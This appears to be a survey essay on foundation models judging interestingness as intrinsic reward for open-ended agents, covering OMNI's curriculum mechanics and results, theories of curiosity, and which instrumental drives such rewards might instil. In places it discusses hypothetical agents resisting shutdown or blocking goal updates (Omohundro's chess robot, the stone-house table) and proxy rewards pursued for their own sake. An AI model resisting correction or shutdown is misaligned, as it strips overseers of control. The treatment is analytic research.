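# Foundation-Model Judgments of Interestingness as Intrinsic Reward for Open-Ended Agents

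## Open-ended agents, intrinsic reward and instrumental drives

Open-ended learning is machine learning without a final task. An agent acts in a large environment, usually a video game or a simulated room, and its designers hope it will keep producing skills or artefacts that are both new and learnable. Without a fixed goal, the agent needs another way to choose what to try next. Since 2023, many designs have used a foundation model, usually a language model, to make that choice. A foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad human-made data. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reason for using one, which is that people write all the time about what interests and bores them, so a model trained on their writing has already learned the difference. The paper calls a foundation model in this role a model of interestingness.

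Much of what people find interesting, such as a better tool or a map of unknown territory, is also useful for almost any purpose. Theorists of AI risk call a tendency to pursue such things an instrumental drive, and some expect capable agents to develop these drives whatever their goals. An agent trained on a foundation model's judgments of interestingness could acquire them more directly, along with curiosity, because its reward would come from pursuing such things.

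### Intrinsic reward

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning or borrow its methods. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action, and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less. Any behavior that earns reward becomes more frequent, including behavior the designer didn't intend to encourage.

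Extrinsic reward is given by the environment for a set task. It is often sparse. An agent in a maze, for example, may wander for a very long time before it reaches the exit and receives any reward, and until then it has no signal to learn from. Intrinsic reward provides a signal computed from the agent's own experience, such as the novelty of a state or the recent progress of its learning. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the usual combination as $r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i}$, the task reward plus a weighted intrinsic reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms with a reward of +1 at the far end. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

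Definitions of "intrinsic" vary. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) starts from psychology, where the word refers to doing something for its inherent satisfaction. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more technical definition, which requires the reward to depend only on what the agent observes during its lifetime. A language model's judgment of interestingness meets that requirement loosely at best, because it scores the agent's own experience by a standard drawn from human text that the agent never saw. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) cites earlier work on evolved rewards which concluded that the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic is a matter of degree. On that scale, a reward based on a language model's judgment belongs somewhere in the middle.

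### Why formulas for novelty disappoint

The curiosity bonus in the maze was prediction error. A separate network learned to predict a compressed description of what the agent would see after each action, and the bonus was the squared difference between the prediction and the result. Familiar places become predictable and stop yielding reward, so the agent moves on. The scheme fails wherever the world contains pure chance. A television showing random static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches, so the reward never runs out. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment by putting a TV in the maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after a long enough run.

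Agents rewarded for prediction error can get stuck on random noise, which stays unpredictable. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both this weakness and its first remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 papers on curiosity. The remedy rewards the agent for reducing its error over time, which it can't do on pure noise. But this reduction is hard to measure. In the test world of *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), where some cells change at random, an agent rewarded for each one-step fall in its error finished with a mean error of 2.939, worse than the 2.348 of an agent that moved at random. Hou and colleagues get a steadier signal from an extra network that estimates how wrong the previous version of the predictor would have been. They prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that their reward is zero exactly when the predictor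 has learned nothing.

Even an agent that filtered out noise perfectly could still spend its time on trivial variations. Zhang and colleagues imagine one that forever lays out silverware in slightly different ways. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar worry about an agent that works through every possible arrangement of the furniture. Each arrangement is new and learnable, but people don't find it interesting. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that any explicit formula for interestingness will end up rewarding output that fits the formula without being interesting, and that this is a reason to ask a language model instead. But the same law may well apply to the language model's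 judgments, since they also become a target once an agent trains on them.

### Open-endedness needs an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal definition of what such agents are supposed to achieve. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, which might be designs, tasks or successive versions of a policy. An observer watches, and at each time $t$ has a statistical model built from everything seen so far. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's loss when it uses its model from time $t$ to predict the artefact of a later time $T$. The sequence is novel if, for a model frozen at any moment, something less predictable always lies further ahead:

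$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is learnable if a longer history always improves the prediction:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

The system is open-ended for that observer if both conditions hold. Television static is not open-ended because the observer soon learns the distribution of the noise, after which nothing is novel. A television that switches to a new, arbitrary distribution whenever someone presses the remote can keep producing novelty, but it isn't open-ended either, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a series of aircraft designs. A mouse finds the designs novel but cannot learn from them, while a superintelligent alien understands them at once and finds nothing new. The series is open-ended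 only for a human engineering student, who finds the designs novel and can learn from them.

The definition accounts for interest through the loss function rather than a separate term, since the observer decides which features of an artefact are worth predicting. Asking a language model what is interesting therefore amounts to using an observer whose loss function has not been written down. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, doubt that a human-like observer is the right choice, because the task that would teach a person most may not be the one that would teach an artificial learner most.

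Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to the definition because an agent could produce novel and learnable policies indefinitely without getting better at anything. They propose to measure how much information about the environment an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and they call an environment open-ended if some agent can make that quantity grow linearly with time. The objection is sound, but their alternative presupposes a reward that already tracks what matters, and designers turned to language models because they lacked one.

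### Seven instrumental drives

The idea of instrumental drives comes from work on the risks of advanced AI. Omohundro (2007), *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain drives, or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example, in the transcript of a talk, Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, is a robot that only plays chess. It has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then play no more chess. It also has reasons to improve its algorithms, which would help it win more games from then on, and to resist changes to its goal, which would make it win fewer games. Acquiring more matter and energy would also help it.

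Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because they raise the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He named five: self-preservation, preservation of final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resource acquisition. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a human-like inner tug. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, though filing one serves most people's goals. The word is still convenient if it means only a tendency in behaviour.

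The seven drives below are Bostrom's five with two additions. Bostrom treats information as part of cognitive enhancement, but it has its own row here because curiosity rewards directly encourage agents to seek it. The other addition, control over future options, is based on keeping one's options open, which is in the longer list in Tarsney (2025), *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* All the examples concern an imaginary game agent whose only goal is to build a stone house.

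| Drive | What the agent pursues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Knowledge of its surroundings | It climbs a hill to see where the stone lies |
| Self-improvement | Greater skill or better reasoning | It practises mining until it wastes fewer blows |
| Better tools | More efficient ways of turning inputs into results | It makes a pickaxe before it starts to dig |
| Resources | Materials, energy, time or space | It stores more wood than the next step needs |
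| Control over future options | Positions from which many outcomes remain within reach | It camps at a crossroads and stays out of a pit |
| Self-preservation | Its own continued operation | It eats before hunger kills it |
| Goal preservation | Keeping its present goals unchanged | It blocks an update that would have it build boats |

Other authors would draw these distinctions differently. In another paper of the same year, Omohundro (2007) also lists a creativity drive that leads to new concepts and devices, which is close to what designers of open-ended agents want.

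Philosophers also dispute how much any such list predicts. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims: that certain things would help with many goals, and that agents will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Tarsney partly defends the idea, showing that several formal notions of power are convergent goals for agents that maximise expected utility. But he also proves that no such notion ranks every pair of options, so in many situations the theory does not predict which one an agent will take. It predicts more about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, but a game character is far from that position.

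The dispute matters less when the list is used as a checklist for a particular agent. One can check whether that agent's reward, curriculum or prompt favours hoarding resources without knowing whether most possible agents would hoard them.

### How a means becomes an end

In Bostrom's argument, every drive is a means to some further goal. An agent has reason to seek information only to the extent that it might improve a later decision, and he notes that in the standard formal model, a fact that will never affect a decision has zero value. An intrinsic reward gives the agent a reason to seek information even when no decision depends on it. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes the prediction error in a curiosity bonus as a proxy for the value of information, and the noisy TV as a case where the proxy fails, because watching static maximises prediction error but tells the agent nothing it can use.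 Training has made prediction error an end in itself, so the agent keeps seeking it after it stops being useful.

Designers sometimes do this deliberately. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) sets out the optimal reward problem, which is to find the intrinsic reward that leads a learning agent to the highest task reward over its lifetime. The agent pursues the intrinsic reward for its own sake, though the designer chose it to raise task reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) similarly traces animals' motivation to evolution. An animal eats because it is hungry, and it gets hungry because natural selection favored animals that did.

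The same thing can happen by accident. Thorstad describes an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys and then, in a setting with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He doubts that a system built on a language model would make this mistake, since any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is silly. His reply is less convincing for many of the agents discussed here, because a small network trained on a language model's judgments receives only the scores, without the understanding behind them.

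A reward encodes a drive, in the sense that matters for borrowed interest, if it favours what serves the drive for its own sake. An agent's behaviour can serve a drive that its reward does not encode. Burda and colleagues note that in some Atari games an agent can get a high score from an artificial reward of +1 for every moment it stays alive, which does encode survival. Their curious agents also avoided dying, although they received no reward for survival and no signal that a game had ended. Death sent them back to the opening of the game, which was boring because they had seen it many times and could predict it well. These agents survived as a means to novelty, and would probably die readily in a game where death led somewhere new.

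### Where a model's judgment enters

A foundation model can influence an open-ended agent by choosing its tasks, assigning its rewards, or choosing the states from which it explores. The literature tends to describe all three as using the model's sense of interest, but each leaves a preference in a different part of the system.

OMNI has a language model sort candidate tasks into interesting and boring, and the agent then practises mostly the interesting ones. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) also has a model invent the tasks, then check each new one against its nearest neighbours in an archive of earlier tasks. Voyager, a Minecraft agent that stores its solutions as programs, also takes its next task from a language model. In OMNI, the agent gets an ordinary reward of +1 for completing the assigned task. Suppose the model always preferred tool-making. The agent would become good at making tools, but nothing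 in its reward would make it prefer tools to anything else, and it should attempt a different task if assigned one. The preference would be in the language model that selects the tasks. The keys and chests example suggests that this separation can fail, since a policy that has seen little besides tool-making may make tools even when assigned something else.

ELLM, a method from Du and colleagues, describes the agent's situation to a language model in words, asks it to suggest goals, and rewards the agent when a caption of what it has just done is close enough in meaning to a suggestion. Of the methods discussed here, only this one uses intrinsic reward in the strict sense. Training moves the language model's preferences into the policy's weights, where they can persist after the language model is removed. How far they persist depends on whether the agent sees the list of suggested goals.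 In the version where it does, it can learn to follow whatever the list contains, but in the version where it doesn't, the policy has to absorb the preferences themselves.

*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) uses a foundation model to choose states. The system keeps an archive of states the agent has reached. In each round, GPT-4 picks the most promising one to return to, chooses actions from there, and decides whether each resulting state is "interestingly new" and should be added to the archive. The system does not train a policy, so any tendency to seek out open doors and unexplored rooms comes from a fixed language model and its prompt, and editing the prompt might reverse that tendency by the next query.

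### Written in, carried in, left out, ruled out

A system can encode a drive by naming it in the prompt or the reward, or by using a model that favours it without being instructed to. Lu and colleagues' prompt defines a promising state as one likely to lead to a solution or to more novel states, which is a plain instruction to seek information. Du and colleagues relied on something like the model's own preferences to get goals that people care about. In their example, drinking water should rank above walking into lava. Their prompt ends with only the question "What do you do?", so a preference for staying alive would have to come largely from the model, though the two sample answers at the top of the prompt could also hint at it.

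A drive can also be omitted in two ways. It is left out when nothing mentions it and the model gives it no weight, and ruled out when a prompt or a rule of the environment removes it. Zhang and colleagues ruled out self-preservation in one of their test worlds, Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They removed the need to find food and fend off enemies, along with the actions for sleeping and placing plants. Agents from that world therefore can't show whether the language model would have found survival interesting.

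Published prompts and game rules can show that a drive is written in or ruled out. They can't show whether a drive is carried in by the model or left out, because they don't mention the drive in either case. Telling these two apart requires observing what the model picks when nobody has told it what to look for.

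## Theoretical reasons to expect human interest to carry some drives and not others

If a language model has learned what people find interesting, theories of human interest should help predict which drives it will favour without instruction. These predictions could fail if the theories are wrong, or if the model has instead learned some other influence on what people write in its training text.

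### The case for borrowing human interest

Zhang and colleagues base their argument for OMNI on the failure of hand-written formulas and on the claim that people often sense what will help them learn new skills or reach goals much later. Children at play pick up skills without meaning to, and scientists explore new areas before anyone knows what the results will be good for. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model trained on enough human writing has learned this sense too.

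The claim about people comes from Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a 2015 book that argues against pursuing ambitious objectives. Both later worked on OMNI. Much of their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing a favourite from a set of images drawn by small neural networks. The software then produced mutated offspring for the next choice. Almost every such network draws a meaningless pattern, yet visitors found butterflies, skulls and a teapot. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley describes starting from an alien face that another user had bred, hoping for more aliens, and finding a car when the eyes moved down the face until they looked like wheels. Someone looking for a car would never have picked the face. The ancestors of a skull don't look like a skull either, so when the researchers set a finished picture as the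 target and had a program select for resemblance to it, the results were usually terrible even after 30,000 generations.

Stanley and Lehman called such intermediate finds stepping stones. They tried to collect them automatically with novelty search, an algorithm that keeps whatever behaves differently from what came before. Novelty stood in for the interestingness that Picbreeder's users had judged for themselves (Quanta Magazine, 2019). Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, report that simulated robots evolved for novelty alone learned to walk, and on average walked significantly better than robots evolved for walking. But novelty is also one of the formulas that Zhang and colleagues distrust. A language model offers a way to use human judgments of interestingness again without needing human users to make them.

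The Picbreeder evidence supports a weaker claim than OMNI needs. The user who saved the alien face did not foresee a car, and Stanley stresses in his slides that innovative processes preserve stepping stones "not because of where they might lead". His explanation, in *The Trap of the Objective (Ep. 288)*, a podcast interview with Jim O'Shaughnessy, is that people who find something interesting draw on everything they have experienced, and they know the past far better than they know a distant goal. The people who developed vacuum tubes weren't thinking about computers, though the first computers needed the tubes. On this account, interest is a learned guess about what kinds of thing tend to lead to further discoveries. It would then resemble an instrumental drive without a goal, a liking for what has usually proved useful. It is unclear how good the guess is, because the famous Picbreeder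 images are the successes and a dead end on the site wasted only a few of a visitor's clicks.

### What interest is

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne traced curiosity to the novelty, uncertainty, conflict and complexity of a stimulus. None of these four properties concerns whether the stimulus is useful or dangerous. Berlyne called them collative variables because, as *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015) explains, judging any of them means comparing elements for similarities and differences. A stimulus can be new compared with the last few minutes or with a whole lifetime. Its complexity grows with the number of distinguishable parts and the differences among them, and falls when the observer perceives the parts as a unit.

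Paul Silvia's appraisal theory adds the observer's abilities. In this theory, a person finds something interesting when they judge it to be new or complex and also judge that they can come to understand it. Most readers would find a page of advanced algebra uninteresting because they don't expect to understand it, and a nursery rhyme uninteresting because it is neither new nor complex. The two judgments closely match novelty and learnability in Hughes and colleagues' formal definition of open-endedness. Neither judgment requires the thing to be pleasant. *Choosing the negative*, a paper on morbid curiosity, cites Silvia for the point that negative as well as positive stimuli arouse interest.

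Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, turns a similar idea into a formula. An observer stores its whole history $h$ and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. If the description takes $C_{\text{old}}(h)$ bits before some learning and $C_{\text{new}}(h)$ bits afterwards, the reward is the number of bits saved:

$$r = C_{\text{old}}(h) - C_{\text{new}}(h).$$

Suppose the history is 60 binary digits, 011011011 and so on. Until the observer notices a pattern, it has to store all 60 bits. Once it discovers that the block 011 repeats 20 times, it can store just the block (3 bits), the number 20 (5 bits) and an instruction to repeat (perhaps 10 bits). The description shrinks from 60 bits to 18, so the reward is 42. Reading the same digits again brings no reward, because the observer already has the short description. Sixty coin flips will almost certainly bring none either,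 because no rule shortens them. Nor will sixty zeros if the observer already knows about repetition, since it can describe them briefly from the start.

Schmidhuber's example of an interesting discovery is Newton's law of gravity, a short rule that can be used to compress records of falling apples. His two extreme examples of boring input are a screen of white noise and a dark room where nothing changes.

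These theories also suggest that interest begins as a means to other goals, although a curious person pursues what interests them for its own sake. Schmidhuber argues that a rule that shortens the record of the past usually helps to predict the future, so any system with goals has reason to look for such rules. He would build curiosity into an agent from the start so that it doesn't have to discover that curiosity is useful. *A rational analysis of curiosity* (Dubey, 2017) proposes that people seek the stimuli that most improve their ability to respond appropriately later. Depending on the environment, those stimuli may be completely new or moderately complex, which would explain why earlier theorists disagreed about which kind people prefer.

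Experiments broadly support the link between interest and learning. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let people choose freely among activities and found evidence that they use both their competence and their rate of improvement to decide. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, by Poli, Meyer and colleagues, found that participants were more likely to stay in an environment while they were learning faster there. Four-year-olds show a similar preference. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 children guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game and tended to switch to characters that were newer and offered more progress.

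Usefulness also affects curiosity, though neither Berlyne's list nor Silvia's two judgments include it. The British Psychological Society reports that in *If it's important, then I'm curious* (Dubey, Griffiths and Lombrozo, 2022), 300 participants each rated ten science questions from a Reddit forum and were more curious about an answer when they thought it would benefit them or society. That result is only a correlation, but an earlier conference paper, *If it's important, then I am curious*, reports that raising a topic's perceived usefulness made people more curious and led them to look for more information, while presenting interesting facts about the topic was not enough.

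### Predictions for the seven drives

None of these authors was writing about instrumental drives. The predictions in the table are therefore inferences from their theories.

| Drive | Inferred treatment by human interest |
|---|---|
| Information | Carried in |
| Self-improvement | Carried in, as the learning of new skills |
| Better tools | Carried in while the tool is new |
| Resources | Mostly left out, beyond a first sample of each kind |
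| Control over future options | Unclear |
| Self-preservation | Left out |
| Goal preservation | Opposed in the choice of tasks |

The prediction about information is the safest, since learning is central to all of these theories. But an agent can need information that isn't interesting. For example, an agent building a stone house may need to know exactly how many blocks remain in a quarry it has visited many times. Interest can also differ from the drive for skill. The experiments on learning progress suggest that people enjoy getting better at things, but they stop improving once they master a skill, and then they lose interest. An agent that wanted the skill for later use would keep practising.

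A first pickaxe is new and easy to understand, and it makes other tasks possible. If the findings on science questions extend to objects, its obvious usefulness should also make it more interesting. The tenth log has none of these attractions, although an agent that sought resources would want it nearly as much as the first. When setting up their Crafter experiments, Zhang and colleagues themselves, rather than the language model, classed collecting two to ten pieces of wood as boring. Most people would probably agree with them.

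Theory gives reasons both for and against expecting human interest to carry a drive for control over future options. Someone who collects stepping stones will usually end up with more paths open. But control also means holding options in reserve and avoiding traps, which is less interesting because very little happens. A one-way drop into an unexplored cave is more interesting than a crossroads, though it leaves fewer ways out. Experiments on what people and models choose are a better guide here than theory.

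Survival is the drive that human interest is least likely to carry, because hunger, pain and fear already motivate people to stay alive. Schmidhuber makes a similar division when he excludes the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day from his theory because it comes from built-in targets for body temperature. He also admits to ignoring the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". The dark room may be the safest place an agent can find, but his formula makes it one of the dullest. Fear can restrain a curious person at the mouth of a cave, but an agent that borrowed only the curiosity would lack that restraint. It might still do some things that keep it alive, such as building a first shelter, because they are new, but it would have little reason to keep eating the same meal.

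Goal preservation should conflict with a taste for new goals. Bench and Lench (2013), in *On the Function of Boredom*, argue that boredom moves people to pursue a new goal when the old one no longer benefits them. Stanley goes further, telling his audience they must be willing to abandon their highest goals to achieve them. An agent with this attitude would leave its stone house unfinished once it had nothing more to learn from building. But the conflict may arise only for small goals. *The bright side of boredom* describes boredom as pushing people towards activities that fit their overall projects, so the task changes while the larger aim stays. An agent whose highest aim was to find interesting things could drop task after task and still have Bostrom's reason to resist attempts to change that aim.

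### From what people write to what interests them

These predictions concern human interest, but a language model learns from human text, which may not match that interest. Psychologists study one source of difference with transmission chains, in which each person retells a story to the next. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, a review of such studies, finds that negative, social and stereotype-consistent details survive best. Language models that summarise the same material show many of the same biases. *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* finds that information about survival also spreads especially well.

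Training text probably contains more about danger than a theory based on novelty and learning would predict, which complicates the prediction that survival is left out. A model might well suggest survival tasks because survival makes a good story. But being interested in danger differs from wanting to avoid it. People read about shark attacks for entertainment, and research on morbid curiosity finds that people who seek intense experiences report more curiosity about morbid events. A model that had picked up this side of human interest could send an agent towards lava because the result would be interesting.

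A subject can also become common in text for different reasons. *From Storytelling to Facebook* separates what people remember and retell from what they choose to share, and tests the same material in both conditions. Both differ from what a person would choose to practise for an afternoon. People write contracts and complaints without finding them interesting, and they seldom describe what everyone already knows, so routine eating and resting may be underrepresented. That would make a model even less likely to judge the dull parts of staying alive interesting.

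A model could learn from people's explicit statements about what interests or bores them, even if most text was written for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't need the amount of text on a subject to match how interesting people find it. This makes their inference more plausible but doesn't prove it. Many such statements are about books, films and ideas, and writers may exaggerate their enthusiasm to impress readers. Using these statements to judge which skill a game character should practise next is a further leap.

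### What teaches a person may not teach a machine

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt that it will generalise, because humans and machines have different learning mechanisms and start from different knowledge. They expect this mismatch to matter most in fields people have not yet explored, where human writing gives little help in telling promising directions from dead ends.

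They add that a language model can judge a piece of data by outside signs, such as whether experts call the subject deep, but has no special insight into what it could still learn. It is also hard to train a model to predict learning progress, because the right answer changes as the learner improves, each training example may require a full training run, and it is difficult to tell which data caused an improvement.

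Measuring what a model has learned may be easier than asking it. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) study models whose predictions improve as they read more observations, without any change to their weights. One of their rewards estimates how much an observation taught the model by measuring how much it improves predictions of everything that follows. They prove that in general environments no reward built from a finite number of such predictions always equals the true information gain. The reward above errs because one state helps to predict the next even when the model has nothing left to learn about how the environment works. The error vanishes over long runs when each result depends on the chosen action and some hidden facts but not on the previous state, as in a series of separate laboratory tests. The proofs assume an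 ideal predictor trained on the right family of environments, and they don't cover a language model that is asked what looks interesting.

Much of this objection doesn't apply to OMNI, because it doesn't rely on the language model to judge what is learnable. It measures the agent's success rate on each task and favours tasks where the rate is changing. The language model then serves as a filter, cutting the weight of any task classified as boring to a thousandth. The filter can still do harm, because the agent will hardly ever practise a repetitive exercise that a person would find tedious, even if it would learn a great deal from it.

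The reply is weaker for the version of OMNI that has no fixed list of tasks. In that version, GPT-4 proposes tasks that it predicts will be both learnable and interesting, and the system measures progress only on tasks that have already been proposed. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato in a kitchen but couldn't yet pick up the apple. GPT-4's first suggestion was to slice the potato with the knife, which looks ambitious. A poor suggestion wastes some training time, but the agent never gets to practise a useful task that GPT-4 doesn't propose.

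Hughes and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that human judgment is the right standard even if a machine could learn faster from another. They treat humans as the most important class of observers because the aim is to produce things that people value. They also raise the safety concern that a superhuman system with a larger memory might go on finding its own output new and learnable after people could no longer follow it. This is a good reason to keep using human interest as a standard, but Hughes and colleagues thereby concede Herrmann and Schmidhuber's point about what would teach a machine most.

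### What recent progress predicts

Herrmann and Schmidhuber's alternative is to predict future progress from past progress. They treat everything the learner knows, together with a new object, as one long string of bits, and follow how the shortest known description shrinks as the learner considers more complex explanations. Suppose the search has covered explanations of up to $t$ bits, and the last one that shortened the description had $\hat m$ bits. They prove that the chance of any further breakthrough is roughly

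$$2^{-(t-\hat m)},$$

leaving out a correction that depends on the length of the data. Each further bit searched without success halves the chance. If the last success came at 20 bits and the search has reached 30, the chance is about one in a thousand. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter, which is surprising, since many existing curricula rank tasks by how large the recent progress was.

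The result depends on what kinds of data the world is likely to contain. It holds if the most likely data are short strings, and also if they are strings produced by short programs. Expected future progress is considerably greater under the second assumption. It is close to zero under a third, the Speed Prior, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run. The theorems also measure effort on a scale that grows faster than any computer could follow. To check whether the pattern holds at realistic scales, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, about 2.3 billion programs in the largest case, for up to 100,000 steps each. Recent progress did predict further progress, and expected progress under the Speed Prior was higher than in theory.

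For a learner with no knowledge of its subject, these results support the rule of thumb of staying with whatever has most recently yielded an insight. They don't show that the rule beats a language model's judgment, because the experiments included neither a language model nor an agent in training. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also allow that knowledge of the subject could help. They compare recognising an object's type to choosing a better assumption about how its progress will continue. For instance, a string that looks like a mathematical proof may deserve more patience than one that looks like noise. A language model might be good at this sort of recognition. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that in rich domains such as biology or weather, a long history of discoveries is more informative than the date of the last one.

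A reward based only on progress would give an agent a drive for information, and perhaps for skill, but a pickaxe and a tune that offered equal progress would earn the same reward. A language model's judgment depends on content, so it could introduce a preference for tools or a fascination with danger that a measure of progress would not.

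## Training experiments in which a language model picks the tasks

In OMNI, a language model filters a curriculum that is otherwise based on learning progress. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained this way learned considerably more than those trained on learning progress alone. The language model's judgments of what humans find interesting may explain only part of the gain, because every boring task in the main experiment was a repeat of another task with a larger number in it.

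### How OMNI measures progress

OMNI trains a single agent on a large pool of tasks. At regular intervals, it tests the agent on every task and updates the chance of drawing each one. Most of this procedure comes from an earlier curriculum for Minecraft.

Zhang and colleagues added a correction for luck. If the agent succeeds at a task with rate $t$, and a policy that acts at random succeeds with rate $t_{\text{rand}}$, the corrected rate is

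$$\frac{t - t_{\text{rand}}}{1 - t_{\text{rand}}}.$$

If random actions complete a task 30% of the time, an agent that also succeeds 30% of the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 65% of the time scores 0.5. Without this correction for chance success, the curriculum included too little practice on tasks that an untrained agent sometimes completes by accident, because they counted as partly learned.

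The program then keeps two running averages for each task. After every test, the recent average $p_{\text{recent}}$ moves a tenth of the way towards the new corrected rate, and the gradual average $p_{\text{gradual}}$ moves a tenth of the way towards the recent one. The recent average is higher than the gradual one while the agent improves, and the gap closes once its performance levels off.

Before measuring the gap, the program passes both averages through a reweighting function with $q = 0.1$:

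$$f(p) = \frac{(1-q)\,p}{p + q(1-2p)}, \qquad \text{progress} = \left|f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}})\right|.$$

The function enlarges differences between low success rates and shrinks differences between high ones. If a task's gradual average is 0.1 and its recent average is 0.2, the function converts them to 0.50 and 0.69, so the task scores about 0.19. A task whose averages are 0.8 and 0.9 scores only about 0.015, although the difference between them is the same. A task also gains weight when the agent is forgetting it, because the score depends on the size of the change, not its direction.

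Theories of interest predict that people lose interest in a skill as they master it. This formula similarly favors tasks that OMNI's agents have only begun to learn, even before OMNI applies the language model's judgments of interestingness.

### How the language model sorts the tasks

An agent that has learned to collect one piece of wood will soon make progress on collecting two, then three, so a curriculum based on progress alone will keep assigning these tasks, up to ten pieces. OMNI uses the language model to prevent this.

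The program ranks the tasks by success rate and puts the highest, say "collect wood", in the interesting set without using the model. It then prompts the model with the information that the agent does this task well, and the model classifies each remaining task as interesting or not. Those classified as not interesting, which might include "collect 2 wood" and the other repeats, go into the boring set. The program then adds the unsorted task with the highest success rate, perhaps "place table", to the interesting set and prompts the model again. The loop ends when every task is in one of the two sets.

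Finally, the program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and rescales the weights so that they sum to one.

In this loop, the model can only reject tasks. The loop considers tasks in an order that depends on the agent's success rates, and it counts a task as interesting if the model hasn't rejected it by then. The model never has to rank tasks against each other, such as getting a pickaxe against seeing the view from a hill, so a preference for one drive over another could appear only as a pattern in the rejections.

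### Results in three worlds

The table gives the median number of tasks that agents learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, and 60% in AI2-THOR.

| World | Language model | OMNI | Learning progress alone | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | GPT-3 | 82 | 55 | 4 |
| BabyAI | GPT-4 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| AI2-THOR | GPT-4 | 13 | 2 | 0 |

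Zhang and colleagues took the 15 tasks in Crafter that they considered unrelated to survival and called them interesting. They added 90 boring tasks, such as "collect 7 wood" and "make 3 stone pickaxe", and 1,023 extremely challenging ones that they assumed the agent would always fail. Uniform sampling therefore spent about nine in ten attempts on the extremely challenging tasks, which made its poor result almost inevitable. Sampling by learning progress is a stronger baseline. Agents trained this way learned 9 of the 15 interesting tasks and averaged a 52% success rate across all 15, compared with 14 tasks and 78% for OMNI. The ranking was the same in three shorter runs with the survival rules restored.

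OMNI's agents also learned more of the boring tasks, roughly 68 against 46, although they hardly ever practised them directly. This is probably because of Crafter's technology tree. An agent has to gather wood, stone, coal and iron to make an iron pickaxe, so it gets plenty of practice at collecting several pieces of wood. A curriculum can therefore treat stockpiling as boring and still produce an agent that is good at it. The tree also explains why the agents learned to make tools. Six of the 15 interesting tasks involve making a pickaxe or a sword, and any curriculum that taught the whole list would have had the same effect.

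BabyAI is a grid of four small rooms with coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors. Zhang and colleagues built 1,364 tasks by chaining up to five instructions, for example "pick up some object, then open some door". OMNI's agents learned only 8 of these tasks, compared with 4 for agents whose tasks were chosen by learning progress alone. Average success across all the tasks stayed below 1% for every method.

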